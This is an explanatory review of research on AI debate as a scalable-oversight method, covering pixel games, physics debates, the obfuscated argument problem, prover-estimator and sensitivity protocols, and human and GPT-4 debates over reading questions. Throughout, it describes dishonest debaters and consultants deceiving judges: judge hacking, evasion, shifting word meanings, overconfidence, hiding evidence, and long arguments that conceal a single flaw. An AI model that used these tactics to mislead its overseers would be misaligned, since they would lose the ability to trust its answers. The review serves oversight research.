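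A longer post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* (2026), examines where the last few points come from. It varies how hard the players optimise, from choosing squares at random to choosing the best available, on six versions of three image collections. Against a fixed judge, the consultant's answers get worse by between 3.1% and 22.8% as it optimises harder, because it finds combinations of squares that fool the judge, while debate holds steady. At full strength, debate beats consultancy on all six versions, but it never beats the weakest consultant by more than 2.9%. That consultant selects no evidence, and its answer amounts to the one the judge favours overall across many random samples of the same image.

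The post concludes that the opponent mostly protects against judge hacking and does little of what the complexity argument describes. That protection could be valuable in training, where judge hacking is the main worry. The result is much weaker evidence that debate lets judges settle questions they otherwise couldn't.

One objection is that the fixed judge had seen only random squares and so could not allow for the motives of whoever chose them. The post therefore also reports results for judges trained on the evidence that each protocol produces. On MNIST, when judges saw only the squares and not the proposed digit, the consultancy judge reached 95.8% accuracy and the best debate judge 92.3%. Overall, debate and consultancy performed about equally well. The debate judges did use the opposition between the players, since accuracy in the best debate format fell to 87.0% when the experimenters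 scrambled which player had revealed which square. Training a judge this way requires correct answers, which a real supervisor would not have, but it brings the judge closer to the one in the theorem, which is limited only in computing power.

The same experiments showed a problem with letting both debaters give the same answer, as the 2018 proposal allows. If the opponent could name its digit right after the proposer, it often did best by naming the same one. The two then tied regardless of what they revealed, so neither gained by showing useful squares, and judge accuracy fell to about 58%. The proposer's answers were still right about 94% of the time in the two-turn version. Judge accuracy rose to 87.8% when the opponent had to wait until all the squares were visible before naming its digit.

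*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) uses a second agent to determine how much evidence the judge needs. In the basic version of the method, one agent reveals part of an image and the other may reveal more. Both have a reason to reveal few pixels, but if the extra pixels change the judge's verdict, the second agent gains a large bonus and the first agent's score falls. The first agent therefore does best by revealing the fewest pixels that lead to a verdict no further pixels would change. Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule for a single agent can reliably achieve this. Such a rule would have to give its top score for revealing nothing when the judge needs nothing more, and the agent could then reveal nothing even when the judge does need more.

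They tested a related version by training a neural network to choose the pixels. On new MNIST images, the network revealed 35 pixels on average, and the judge was right more than 98.5% of the time. During one training run, the network cut too many pixels and lost important information, then recovered as the reward for changing the verdict took effect. Unlike the players in the 2018 experiment, the network had to apply what it had learned to new images without searching for the best pixels each time.

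### "Knows more" in place of "thinks better"

Irving and colleagues chose to "replace 'thinks better' with 'knows more'" by hiding the image from the judge. The full image represents everything a person could never take in, and each pixel represents one point in a discussion.

Hiding information from the judge, as the later experiments with hidden stories also did, made it possible to test debate years before models could argue better than their judges. But it changes the judge's problem, because a judge who could see the whole digit would not need a debate. Someone judging a very long proof may still be unable to follow it after being given every page.

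Irving and colleagues also built a website where people could play a game closer to an argument. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see. The players can say anything, true or false, and draw rectangles that the judge sees on a blank background. Each player may reveal only one pixel during the game.

Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the picture shows a cat and that the centre of a small rectangle is its green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, replies that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, and Alice reveals it. She can usually save her pixel until then, because if she lied about a colour, Bob could use his pixel to expose the lie. If he doesn't use it, he in effect concedes the point.

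Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found lying extremely difficult. According to their blog post, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to invent a detailed lie. They published no win rates. A fast AI system might have much less trouble keeping a detailed lie consistent, so the honest players' success may be partly due to the limits of human liars. Irving and colleagues thought a reader could accept that debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it would work for complex moral questions. They left formal experiments to others.

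### When revealing features is enough

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, turned the pixel game into a mathematical model called feature debate. The world is a long list of features, and the question depends on some of them. Two debaters each give an answer and then take turns revealing one feature at a time, up to *N* each. The judge starts with correct probabilities and updates them correctly on what the debaters reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

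Suppose there are many lamps, each with a 10% chance of being on regardless of the others. The question is whether lamps 1, 2 and 3 are all on, and they are. If each debater can reveal three lamps, the honest one shows all three and wins. If each can reveal only two, the honest debater shows lamps 1 and 2, and the liar shows lamps 4 and 5, which are irrelevant to the question. The judge now thinks there is a 10% chance that lamp 3 is on, so "no" wins, even though everything the liar revealed was true.

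Kovařík and Carey prove in general that the truth wins if the question depends on at most *N* features, because either debater can reveal everything that matters without the other's help. They also prove that with one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible. Other questions leave the judge undecided until the end. For example, if each lamp is equally likely to be on or off and the question is whether an odd number of the three lamps are on, the judge stays at 50% until all three are visible. A debater can also stall by revealing an unlikely problem that the opponent must spend a turn explaining away.

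Debate does better when each feature is independent evidence for or against an answer. Each side then reveals its *N* strongest pieces, and the order makes no difference. The judge errs only to the extent that one side has more unrevealed evidence than the other.

Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of play, which can matter a great deal when debates go badly. If the result changes substantially, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. By this test too, making the liar commit to a digit made the 2018 game more reliable. With four pixels, moving second instead of first gained the honest player 17 points when the liar could switch digits, but only three when the liar had to commit.

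The model leaves out the commitments that made the cat-or-dog game work. Alice and Bob could make broad claims about eyes and grass and then had to stay consistent with them, but the model's debaters can only reveal features. Kovařík and Carey think such commitments are critical to debate's success, because consistency is easier for the side that is describing the real world.

### How close the pixel game came to the theorem

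The pixel game fails three of the five conditions the complexity argument requires. Its judge lacks information as well as computing power. The players only reveal more pixels, whereas the cat-or-dog players narrowed their dispute to a small claim. At the end, the judge has to interpret all the revealed pixels together, and it does this badly enough that a liar can often convince it that a 4 is a 9.

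The honest program can find its winning moves, mainly because the experimenters told it the right digit and gave it as much search as the liar. Near-best play is the condition the game comes closest to testing. The programs could query the actual judge about the actual image thousands of times before each move, so they did not have to guess what would persuade it. The search was imperfect, as the effect of averaging over repeated games shows, but few later experiments had debaters this close to their best, because nobody can search through the possible sentences of an argument in the same way.

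## Debates that split an argument into smaller claims

The complexity argument requires debaters to narrow a dispute to a small claim, which they never did in the pixel game. A team at OpenAI tried this with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about physics puzzles in which one person defended the right answer and another a wrong one. The honest side did not win reliably, so the team kept changing the rules. One problem remained after every change, and theorists have since designed several protocols to address it.

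### Physics puzzles

Members of the team and hired contractors played the debaters. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but a firm grasp of the concepts. One puzzle is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the meltwater fills that space. The team also tried hiding a text from the judge, but preferred physics because the judge then has to deal with unfamiliar concepts. A judge who can read the whole question and still can't work out the answer is also closer to the judge in the theorem.

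The team first planned a trial to measure how accurately people judged debates. Debaters would take turns writing up to 350 characters, and many online workers would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with that of judges who had seen nothing and judges who had read a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But the workers rushed, and the results were still unreliable after the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

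Barnes and colleagues then dropped the statistical comparison and set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. They reasoned that if honesty has the systematic advantage the theory predicts, it should win almost always, and that they could quickly see whether it did. They published no accuracy figures to compare with the target. The people who wrote the rules also played many of the debates and changed the rules as they went along, and in one debate Barnes played both sides. The work therefore gives no estimate of how often debate succeeds. It is better evidence about how debate fails, because a tactic that defeats an honest expert in front of an attentive judge is a problem even if it appeared in only a few debates.

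### New rules for each way of cheating

In free-text debates, dishonest debaters got away with being evasive. When one honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. Dishonest debaters also did well when they set the terms of the discussion, because they could then use individually true claims to lead the judge to a wrong answer.

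The team replaced free-text debates with recursive ones, in which each round takes up one disputed part of the previous round. Both debaters write an argument at the same time, using two to four claims and at most 250 characters. Each then objects to parts of the other's argument, and the other concedes or challenges each objection. One challenged objection becomes the whole subject of the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, or when no challenged objection is left, the judge decides the last round, and its winner wins the debate. The team told judges that exactly one debater was honest, so a judge could look for a single clear lie instead of weighing two long cases.

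Short claims are often ambiguous, and dishonest debaters exploited this. In one debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but that doesn't make the water spill, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline. If it means the ice and air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater can use whichever meaning supports the step being challenged, and the honest one struggles to explain the switch in 250 characters.

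Cross-examination is meant to stop a debater from shifting between meanings of an ambiguous term. A debater can question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't fit its answer to the step under attack. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that displacement increases. If several copies disagree, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes. In one, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question.

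In the complexity analogy, ambiguity arises when the state of a computation is too large to describe to the judge. The 2018 theorem does not cover such computations. Cross-examination extends the result from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that can be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues found cross-examination promising in several examples.

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, list further tactics and the rules they adopted in response.

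| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| dodging questions and steering away from weak points | each round deals with one disputed claim |
| making true claims that together suggest something false | debaters can also dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| using a term in two senses | cross-examination |
| returning to the same question so that the debate never ends | a debater pays part of its score to choose the next claim |
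| claiming to be 99.99% sure when 98% is justified | a scoring rule that punishes confident mistakes heavily |

The last rule was needed because a judge who picks the better forecast would side with the overconfident debater 98 times out of 100. Under this rule, that debater gains a little in those 98 cases and loses far more in the other two.

### A chain with one false step

Suppose a dishonest debater supports a false conclusion with a chain of 100 steps, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. One step is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a 1% chance of being the false one. If the honest debater picks a step at random, the judge examines a true step 99 times out of 100 and sides with the dishonest debater. Repeatedly splitting the chain in half doesn't help, because the honest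 debater has to guess which half contains the false step about seven times in a row.

If the judge instead distrusts any long argument whose opponent insists that it contains a hidden flaw, a liar can say that about an honest chain of 100 true steps and win. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem. Whether or not the argument contains a flaw, one debater calls it sound, the other calls it flawed, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be true. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false step among 100, the judge would have to check 95 of them.

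Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a liar can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. To defend a false claim *F*, the liar picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". If *A* is true, the second assertion is false. If *A* is false, the first assertion is false, and the second counts as true by the rules of logic. So exactly one of the two is false, and finding out which requires finding out whether *A* is true. The liar can split both assertions in a similar way. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims, exactly one of which is false.

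RSA-2048 is a very large number from cryptography. Mathematicians know it is the product of two primes, but no known method can feasibly find them. A liar who says it has no prime factors can claim there are none below some number *X* and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is hard, so failing to find a factor is weak evidence that none exists.

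The researchers thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart. They believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they were studying, and they published three as trees of claims. Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two honest trees had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim for the honest side to win. A reader asked below the post whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the dishonest trees, and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The trees make it plausible that the problem occurs outside cryptography, but they don't show how often an expert new to the argument would miss the flaw.

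Obfuscated arguments break the condition that the honest side is able to find its winning moves. Greater skill does not necessarily solve this, because the dishonest debater gains the same skill in training. Debaters who can search 100 steps for a flaw can also write arguments with 10,000 steps. Barnes and Christiano add that experts know many things from long experience rather than from a chain of reasoning. An expert may know from experience that a conclusion is wrong, but that experience may not help them find the mistake in an unfamiliar argument for it.

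They concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish a conclusion if the argument is either small enough that somebody could find a single flaw in it or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. Doubly-efficient debate relies on the argument being small, because the honest debater has to write it out in full. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a computation that is short in a form an AI system can judge may be far too long to write out in a form people can judge. Later protocols have therefore relied on robustness.

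### Estimating where the error might be

In the physics debates, the honest debater had to find the lie. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaced that task with an easier one. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each claim a probability of being true, and the prover has to show that these estimates are wrong.

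1. The prover answers the question yes or no, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. A consistency check compares the estimator's new probabilities with its old one. The protocol draws a random set of true and false values for the subclaims from the new probabilities and works out whether the main claim would then be true. The prover gains if the result differs from the old probability in the direction it named, and loses if the result differs in the other direction. The size of the difference sets the amount.
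5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and this verdict takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also gets a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator's first probability favours the prover's answer. The stakes rise each round, so a prover who catches a bad estimate late can make up for earlier losses.

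Suppose the prover presents all 100 steps of the chain with one false step as subclaims at once. The estimator gives the conclusion a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%, and states that exactly one step is false. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the check. The prover then picks a step and says that 99% is too low. The judge finds the step true in 99 cases out of 100, and the prover gains 0.01. In the remaining case, the prover loses 0.99. The average gain is 0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0. Under ordinary recursion, the prover would have won with the same argument 99% of the time.

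Now suppose that all 100 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same probabilities. The honest prover gains 0.01 every time, which is more than the liar gets but very little given that the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion. The gain is small because the estimator spread its error over 100 steps, leaving very little to penalize in each one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the honest prover can find a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. For the chain, ρ is 100, because a 1% error on each step can add up to complete error about the conclusion. If the claim is instead that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 do, at least ten of those 40 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. An estimator who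 denies the conclusion outright must then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some study, and the prover can pick that study.

If an argument is stable, a prover who knows the answer to every subclaim can secure a minimum reward by being honest. For any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below that level with only moderately more computing power than the prover. The bound on this extra computing power grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so it stays moderate only when rounds have few subclaims. An honest prover whose only argument is unstable may lose, but a dishonest prover gains nothing from instability, so stability affects the protocol's usefulness and not its safety. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments because they can fail at any step, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest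 leaving those parts of an argument to proof-checking software.

The original theorem defined stability incorrectly, an error that three new co-authors found and corrected in a July 2026 revision. The corrected guarantee against lying still applies only on average over many questions, not to each one. It also assumes that the estimator adapts fully to whatever the prover does, so the paper recommends updating the estimator several times for each prover update during training. A larger gap between theory and practice is that the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that consults the true answers, which nobody has in the cases that matter. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find one.

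### A stronger guarantee and its price

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presented a simpler protocol that needs no estimates. The proposer splits its claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. The critic then calculates how sensitive the argument is to errors, which turns out to equal ρ. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise the critic picks a subclaim at random, with more weight on those that matter more to the conclusion, so it never needs to know which subclaim is false. The proposer has to defend the chosen subclaim in the next round, and the judge checks the claim that remains at the end.

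If the proposer falsely claims that 40 of the 60 studies support the drug when at most 30 do, at least ten of the 40 must be false. A critic who picks one of the 40 at random therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a false one. If each of three levels of the argument has this structure, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching the lie, and just under 300 debates catch it 99% of the time. Checking every branch would require checking 60 × 60 × 60 = 216,000 claims.

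This guarantee holds for every individual question. Whatever the other side does, an honest proposer with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, and an honest critic almost always exposes a false answer over enough repetitions. Honest play is therefore always each side's best choice, which Li and colleagues expect to make training more stable than in prover-estimator debate.

This approach requires many repeated debates and rejects some true arguments. With a limit of 4, a proposer who offers the chain of 100 steps loses even if every step is true. If the limit is raised to 100, each debate has only a 1% chance of catching a false step, so it takes about 460 debates to catch one 99% of the time. Checking all 100 steps would take less work. Grouping the steps into ten sets of ten makes no difference, because the sensitivities of the two levels multiply to 100.

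Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for verdicts. For arguments that depend on every step, obfuscation is therefore a limit of the whole approach rather than a fault in particular rules. They see two possible ways around it. A protocol could use the critic's ability to solve the same problems as the proposer, or it could rely on assumptions about how human judgements are structured. They doubt that the known techniques based on such assumptions would work for people. Both new protocols seem likely to reject the honest physics arguments in the OpenAI trees, which have dozens of claims and little room for error in any of them.

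### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) to play prover-estimator debate. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was the right answer to a QuALITY question. The prover split the claim into subclaims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the prover chose which one to pursue. Two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked the final claims by majority vote over several attempts.

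The main run used the smallest model and lasted up to 100 training rounds. After every round, Guan and Hou adjusted the estimator to reduce its Brier score, the squared difference between its probabilities and the truth labels assigned by the stronger models. They used reinforcement learning to update the prover every fifth round, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for reaching correct answers.

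Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly changed from the original model's. The larger models showed similar fluctuations, with rewards near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the subclaims drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level even though it was given the story.

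Guan and Hou link these failures to assumptions of the theory that did not hold. The estimator was not well calibrated, the arguments were not stable, the prover did not learn to respond to the estimator, and the verdicts on final claims were noisy. They conclude that the game's incentives are structurally mismatched with what reinforcement learning can teach, and that scale alone does not explain the failure.

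The experiment does not support such a broad conclusion. The prover barely changed during training, so the results show little about where the game's incentives would have led it. Models this small may be unable to split a claim about a long story into sensible parts, and Guan and Hou list model size and computing power among their limitations. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. Guan and Hou describe two baselines, direct answering and ordinary recursive debate, but don't report results for either, or how often the trained system answered the questions correctly. Some of the apparently perfect scores in their untrained comparison came from debates in which the estimator had failed to give a valid probability.

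The set-up also differed from the protocol in important ways. The estimator learned from labels on its subclaims, whereas in the theory it learns only from the game's rewards. The models that checked the final claims were far more capable than the debaters, whereas debate is meant for cases where the checker is less capable. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing time and built no arguments with hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the protocol protects against obfuscation. They recommend first making the verdicts reliable, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate, and then testing the pair on deep arguments with a planted error.

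## People debating reading-comprehension questions

In 2022 and 2023, researchers based mainly at New York University published three studies in which people debated questions about long stories. Unlike the physics debates, these studies produced figures for how often judges were right. In the two studies from 2022, judges who read arguments for both sides were no more accurate than judges who did not. In the 2023 study, judges of debates picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for judges who heard from a single consultant.

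### Stories with known answers

All three studies took their questions from QuALITY, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). Its passages average about 5,000 tokens, and the question writers read the whole passage first. People with time to read scored 93.5%, but those under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming and searching for keywords are often not enough.

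The questions also have known answers, so the researchers can score the verdict. Each question has four options, but the debate studies kept only the right one and a wrong one that many readers had found tempting.

### One argument for each side

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through a freelancing website. A writer read the passage and argued for one of the two options in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three excerpts from the text. Neither writer saw the other's argument. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large for a wrong answer because wrong answers are harder to defend.

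The judges were 194 online workers, who could look at the whole passage for only 90 seconds. Most passages were science fiction stories of about 5,000 words, so someone reading 250 words a minute would get through less than a tenth of one. Some judges had only the passage. Others also had the excerpts for both answers, and could click on an excerpt to go to its place in the story. In the remaining condition, judges had the passage, the excerpts and the arguments.

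The table gives judge accuracy, split by how the researchers picked the wrong option. Some wrong options had fooled people who read in a hurry, some had seemed the most tempting to people who read the whole story, and about half met both criteria.

| What judges could see | Tempted hurried readers | Tempted full readers | Tempted both |
|---|---|---|---|
| passage | 70.2% | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| passage and excerpts | 74.0% | 72.3% | 73.3% |
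| passage, excerpts and arguments | 71.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |

The excerpts raised accuracy by four to ten percentage points. Adding the arguments lowered it by two to five points, though Parrish and colleagues conclude only that the arguments had no clear effect. Judges given both excerpts and arguments still did slightly better than judges given only the passage. Judges therefore seem to have benefited from the evidence that two opposed writers selected, but not from the writers' reasoning about it.

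Judges favored longer arguments, although arguments for right and wrong answers were equally long on average. Every ten extra words in an argument made judges about one percentage point more likely to choose the answer it supported. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges said they had ignored the arguments, some from the start and some after being misled. These judges were no more or less accurate than those who used the arguments.

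### Adding a rebuttal

Because the writers had worked separately, nobody had pointed out the flaws in misleading arguments. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore hired new writers to attack the existing arguments, who could also add excerpts. The researchers also chose judges more carefully, keeping the better half of a pilot group of 32, and allowed up to five minutes for each judgment.

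Judges gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the rebuttals. For comparison, they also judged questions with the passage and excerpts but no arguments. Judges could abstain, and the researchers tried two payment schemes, one that made abstaining worthwhile for judges who were less than 60% sure and another that raised the threshold to 75%.

Under the 60% scheme, judges who had read arguments and rebuttals were right on 72.2% of questions and wrong on 20.7%. Judges who had not read them were right on 74.8% and wrong on 17.5%. Judges abstained more under the 75% scheme. They were right on 64.7% of questions and wrong on 13.3% with the arguments, and right on 66.7% and wrong on 13.7% without them. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant.

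Members of the team read all the arguments for four randomly chosen passages and gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation for the result. Most rebuttals also addressed the argument they were assigned. But the openings for wrong answers scored 7.2, almost as high as the 7.5 for right answers, which suggests that a judge could learn little from the quality of the writing. Some questions also required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and both answers to these could be defensible. The exchange ended with the rebuttals, so writers never had to defend any false claims they made in them.

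### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues changed most of this setup in 2023. Judges had no access to the story, but they could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate. The 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team and six members of the research team, took turns as debaters and judges.

Each debater wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's. They then replied in turn, with up to 750 characters each per round, of which 250 could be quotations. The software highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. Between rounds the judge asked questions and stated a probability for each answer, which the debaters could see. The team chose questions that most hurried readers had got wrong and that a reader was unlikely to be able to answer from any single sentence of the story.

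A judge's score was log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability given to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who gives 99% to the wrong answer scores below −6.6, so judges had good reason not to exaggerate their confidence.

The team ran 413 sessions, some with people as the debaters or consultants and some with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's strongest model at the time. The judges were always people. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between how confident judges were and how often they were right.

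| Who argued | Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Calibration error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
| people | consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

Before a debate began, judges nearly always gave each answer a probability close to 50%, so they would have done little better than chance without the debate. Michael and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%, because a few questions had a wrong or disputable official answer. Debate between people therefore raised accuracy most of the way from chance to that maximum, and took fewer rounds than consultancy.

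Judges scored better than −1, the score for answering 50% and stopping immediately, only in debates between people. Judges of human consultants were right 74% of the time but still scored below −1, partly because long sessions lowered their scores and partly because they were too confident in some wrong verdicts. Debate reduced this overconfidence but did not eliminate it. When judges of human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right 88% of the time. If such verdicts were used as rewards in training, roughly one in eight of the most confident ones would reward the lying debater.

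The ten-point advantage over consultancy is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The team began the debates in February but didn't add consultancy until June, when the participants were already practised at judging debates and still learning to question a consultant. This may have made debate look somewhat better than it is.

### An invoice in a stolen car

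One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sells ammunition to two Cuban agents. Debater A defended the right answer, that Pashkov wanted a scapegoat for his own plans. Debater B argued that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

B seemed to have the better evidence. During the sale, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." A quoted a later scene in which the Cubans, arrested over a cache of arms, claim that "a fat little Russian" has framed them. The judge overlooked the mention of arms in A's quotation and moved to 70% confidence in B.

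A pointed out the oversight in the next round, and the judge put A's answer at 60%. The judge then asked A how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, and asked B, for the second time, to quote the whole scene of the sale. A quoted a sentence in which Pashkov leaves an invoice taken from the Cubans on the seat of a stolen car. B quoted the scene, which included the moment when Pashkov slips the invoice into his pocket. The judge noticed that A's evidence came later in the story than B's and that B hadn't disputed it. The judge gave A's answer 99% and ended the debate after three rounds.

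A different judge got the same question in a consultancy, with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer. The consultant relied on the remark about disturbances. When the judge asked what an opponent might cite, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but left out their claim that someone had framed them, and never mentioned that the invoice was in the car. The consultant did quote the lines in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but these mean little to a reader who doesn't know what he does with it. After 11 speeches the judge suspected that the consultant was hiding something, but still chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence.

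GPT-4 also debated the question against itself. Both sides quoted the remark about disturbances and the discovery of the invoice, and agreed that Pashkov had framed the Cubans. They disagreed about whether this was the purpose of the sale or just one more way of making trouble, which the quotations did not settle. The judge stayed at 50% for several rounds, complained that the argument had become circular, and stopped at 65% for the right answer.

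Michael and colleagues chose this example because debate succeeded where consultancy failed, so it shows how an opponent can help but can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

### Why judges went wrong

The team read every session between people that ended in a wrong verdict, about 25 in each format, and noted the causes. A verdict could have more than one cause.

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

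Wrong verdicts in debate had more varied causes. In 46% of them, the honest debater had not used important evidence from the story. In 38%, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. Judges also stopped too soon. They gave 25% of the wrong verdicts after a single round, and another 8% as soon as they had switched sides, before anyone could respond to the new reasoning. Irving and colleagues had warned in 2018 that judges should not end a debate just because they feel certain.

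Michael and colleagues find this pattern encouraging. Better training could correct hasty judges and careless honest debaters, whereas it would only make consultants better at hiding evidence. But training would improve dishonest debaters too. They may also have missed strong moves, which are harder to find in transcripts because the reader has to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

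With GPT-4 arguing, judges were about equally accurate in debate and consultancy. GPT-4 debaters quoted roughly a third as much new text per round as people did, often repeated old quotations, and engaged less with their opponents. GPT-4 consultants were also unconvincing when they defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. Some judges learned to ask for a summary of the story or for the case for the other answer, and the model's replies would reveal that it was defending the wrong one.

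Replacing GPT-4 with people raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. Michael and colleagues take this as a sign that greater skill in arguing makes debate work better and consultancy work worse. That trend would be desirable for supervising stronger systems, but the evidence is weak because the comparison covers only two levels of skill, neither change is statistically significant on its own, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill.

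### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest, because the studies used different baselines. In the 2022 study, the baseline judges read excerpts chosen by both sides but no arguments, which tested whether the arguments added anything. The 2023 study compared debate with a single consultant, and no judge saw the quotations alone. Arguments may add little to well-chosen quotations from two sides, and two opponents may also provide better quotations than one consultant.

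A later result from a model judge fits this reading. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) showed the judge two consultancies side by side, one for each answer. Neither consultant had seen the other's case. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy.

The unaided baseline also changed. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that when the text is hidden, a judge who answers alone has less information than a judge of a debate, which makes the unaided baseline easy to beat. The 2022 judges could search the story themselves and were right about 70% of the time without help. The 2023 judges started from 50%, so the debaters had much more room to improve their accuracy.

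Michael and colleagues suggest that the outcomes differed because their debates could go on indefinitely, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not see the story. Later experiments have tested some of these explanations more than others.

Questions from the judge are the easiest feature of debate to rule out as necessary. In Khan and colleagues' study, people judged debates between language models with identical accuracy whether or not they could intervene. This result may not hold for human debaters. In pilots without questions from the judge, Michael and colleagues found that judges stayed confused about basic points and that honest debaters stopped too early because they thought they had already won. They did not measure how much this mattered.

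Longer debates have not helped much in experiments that varied only length. In the two-turn study, a round of rebuttals made no significant difference. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with model judges and found no gain, and weaker judges got worse. In the 2026 mathematics runs of Kenton and colleagues, an extra turn helped a deliberately weakened judge but not the standard one. These results do not quite test Michael and colleagues' explanation, which is that a debater who knows another round may always follow has a reason not to lie in this one, even if the debate turns out to be short. No experiment has compared open-ended debates with debates of the same length whose end the debaters could foresee.

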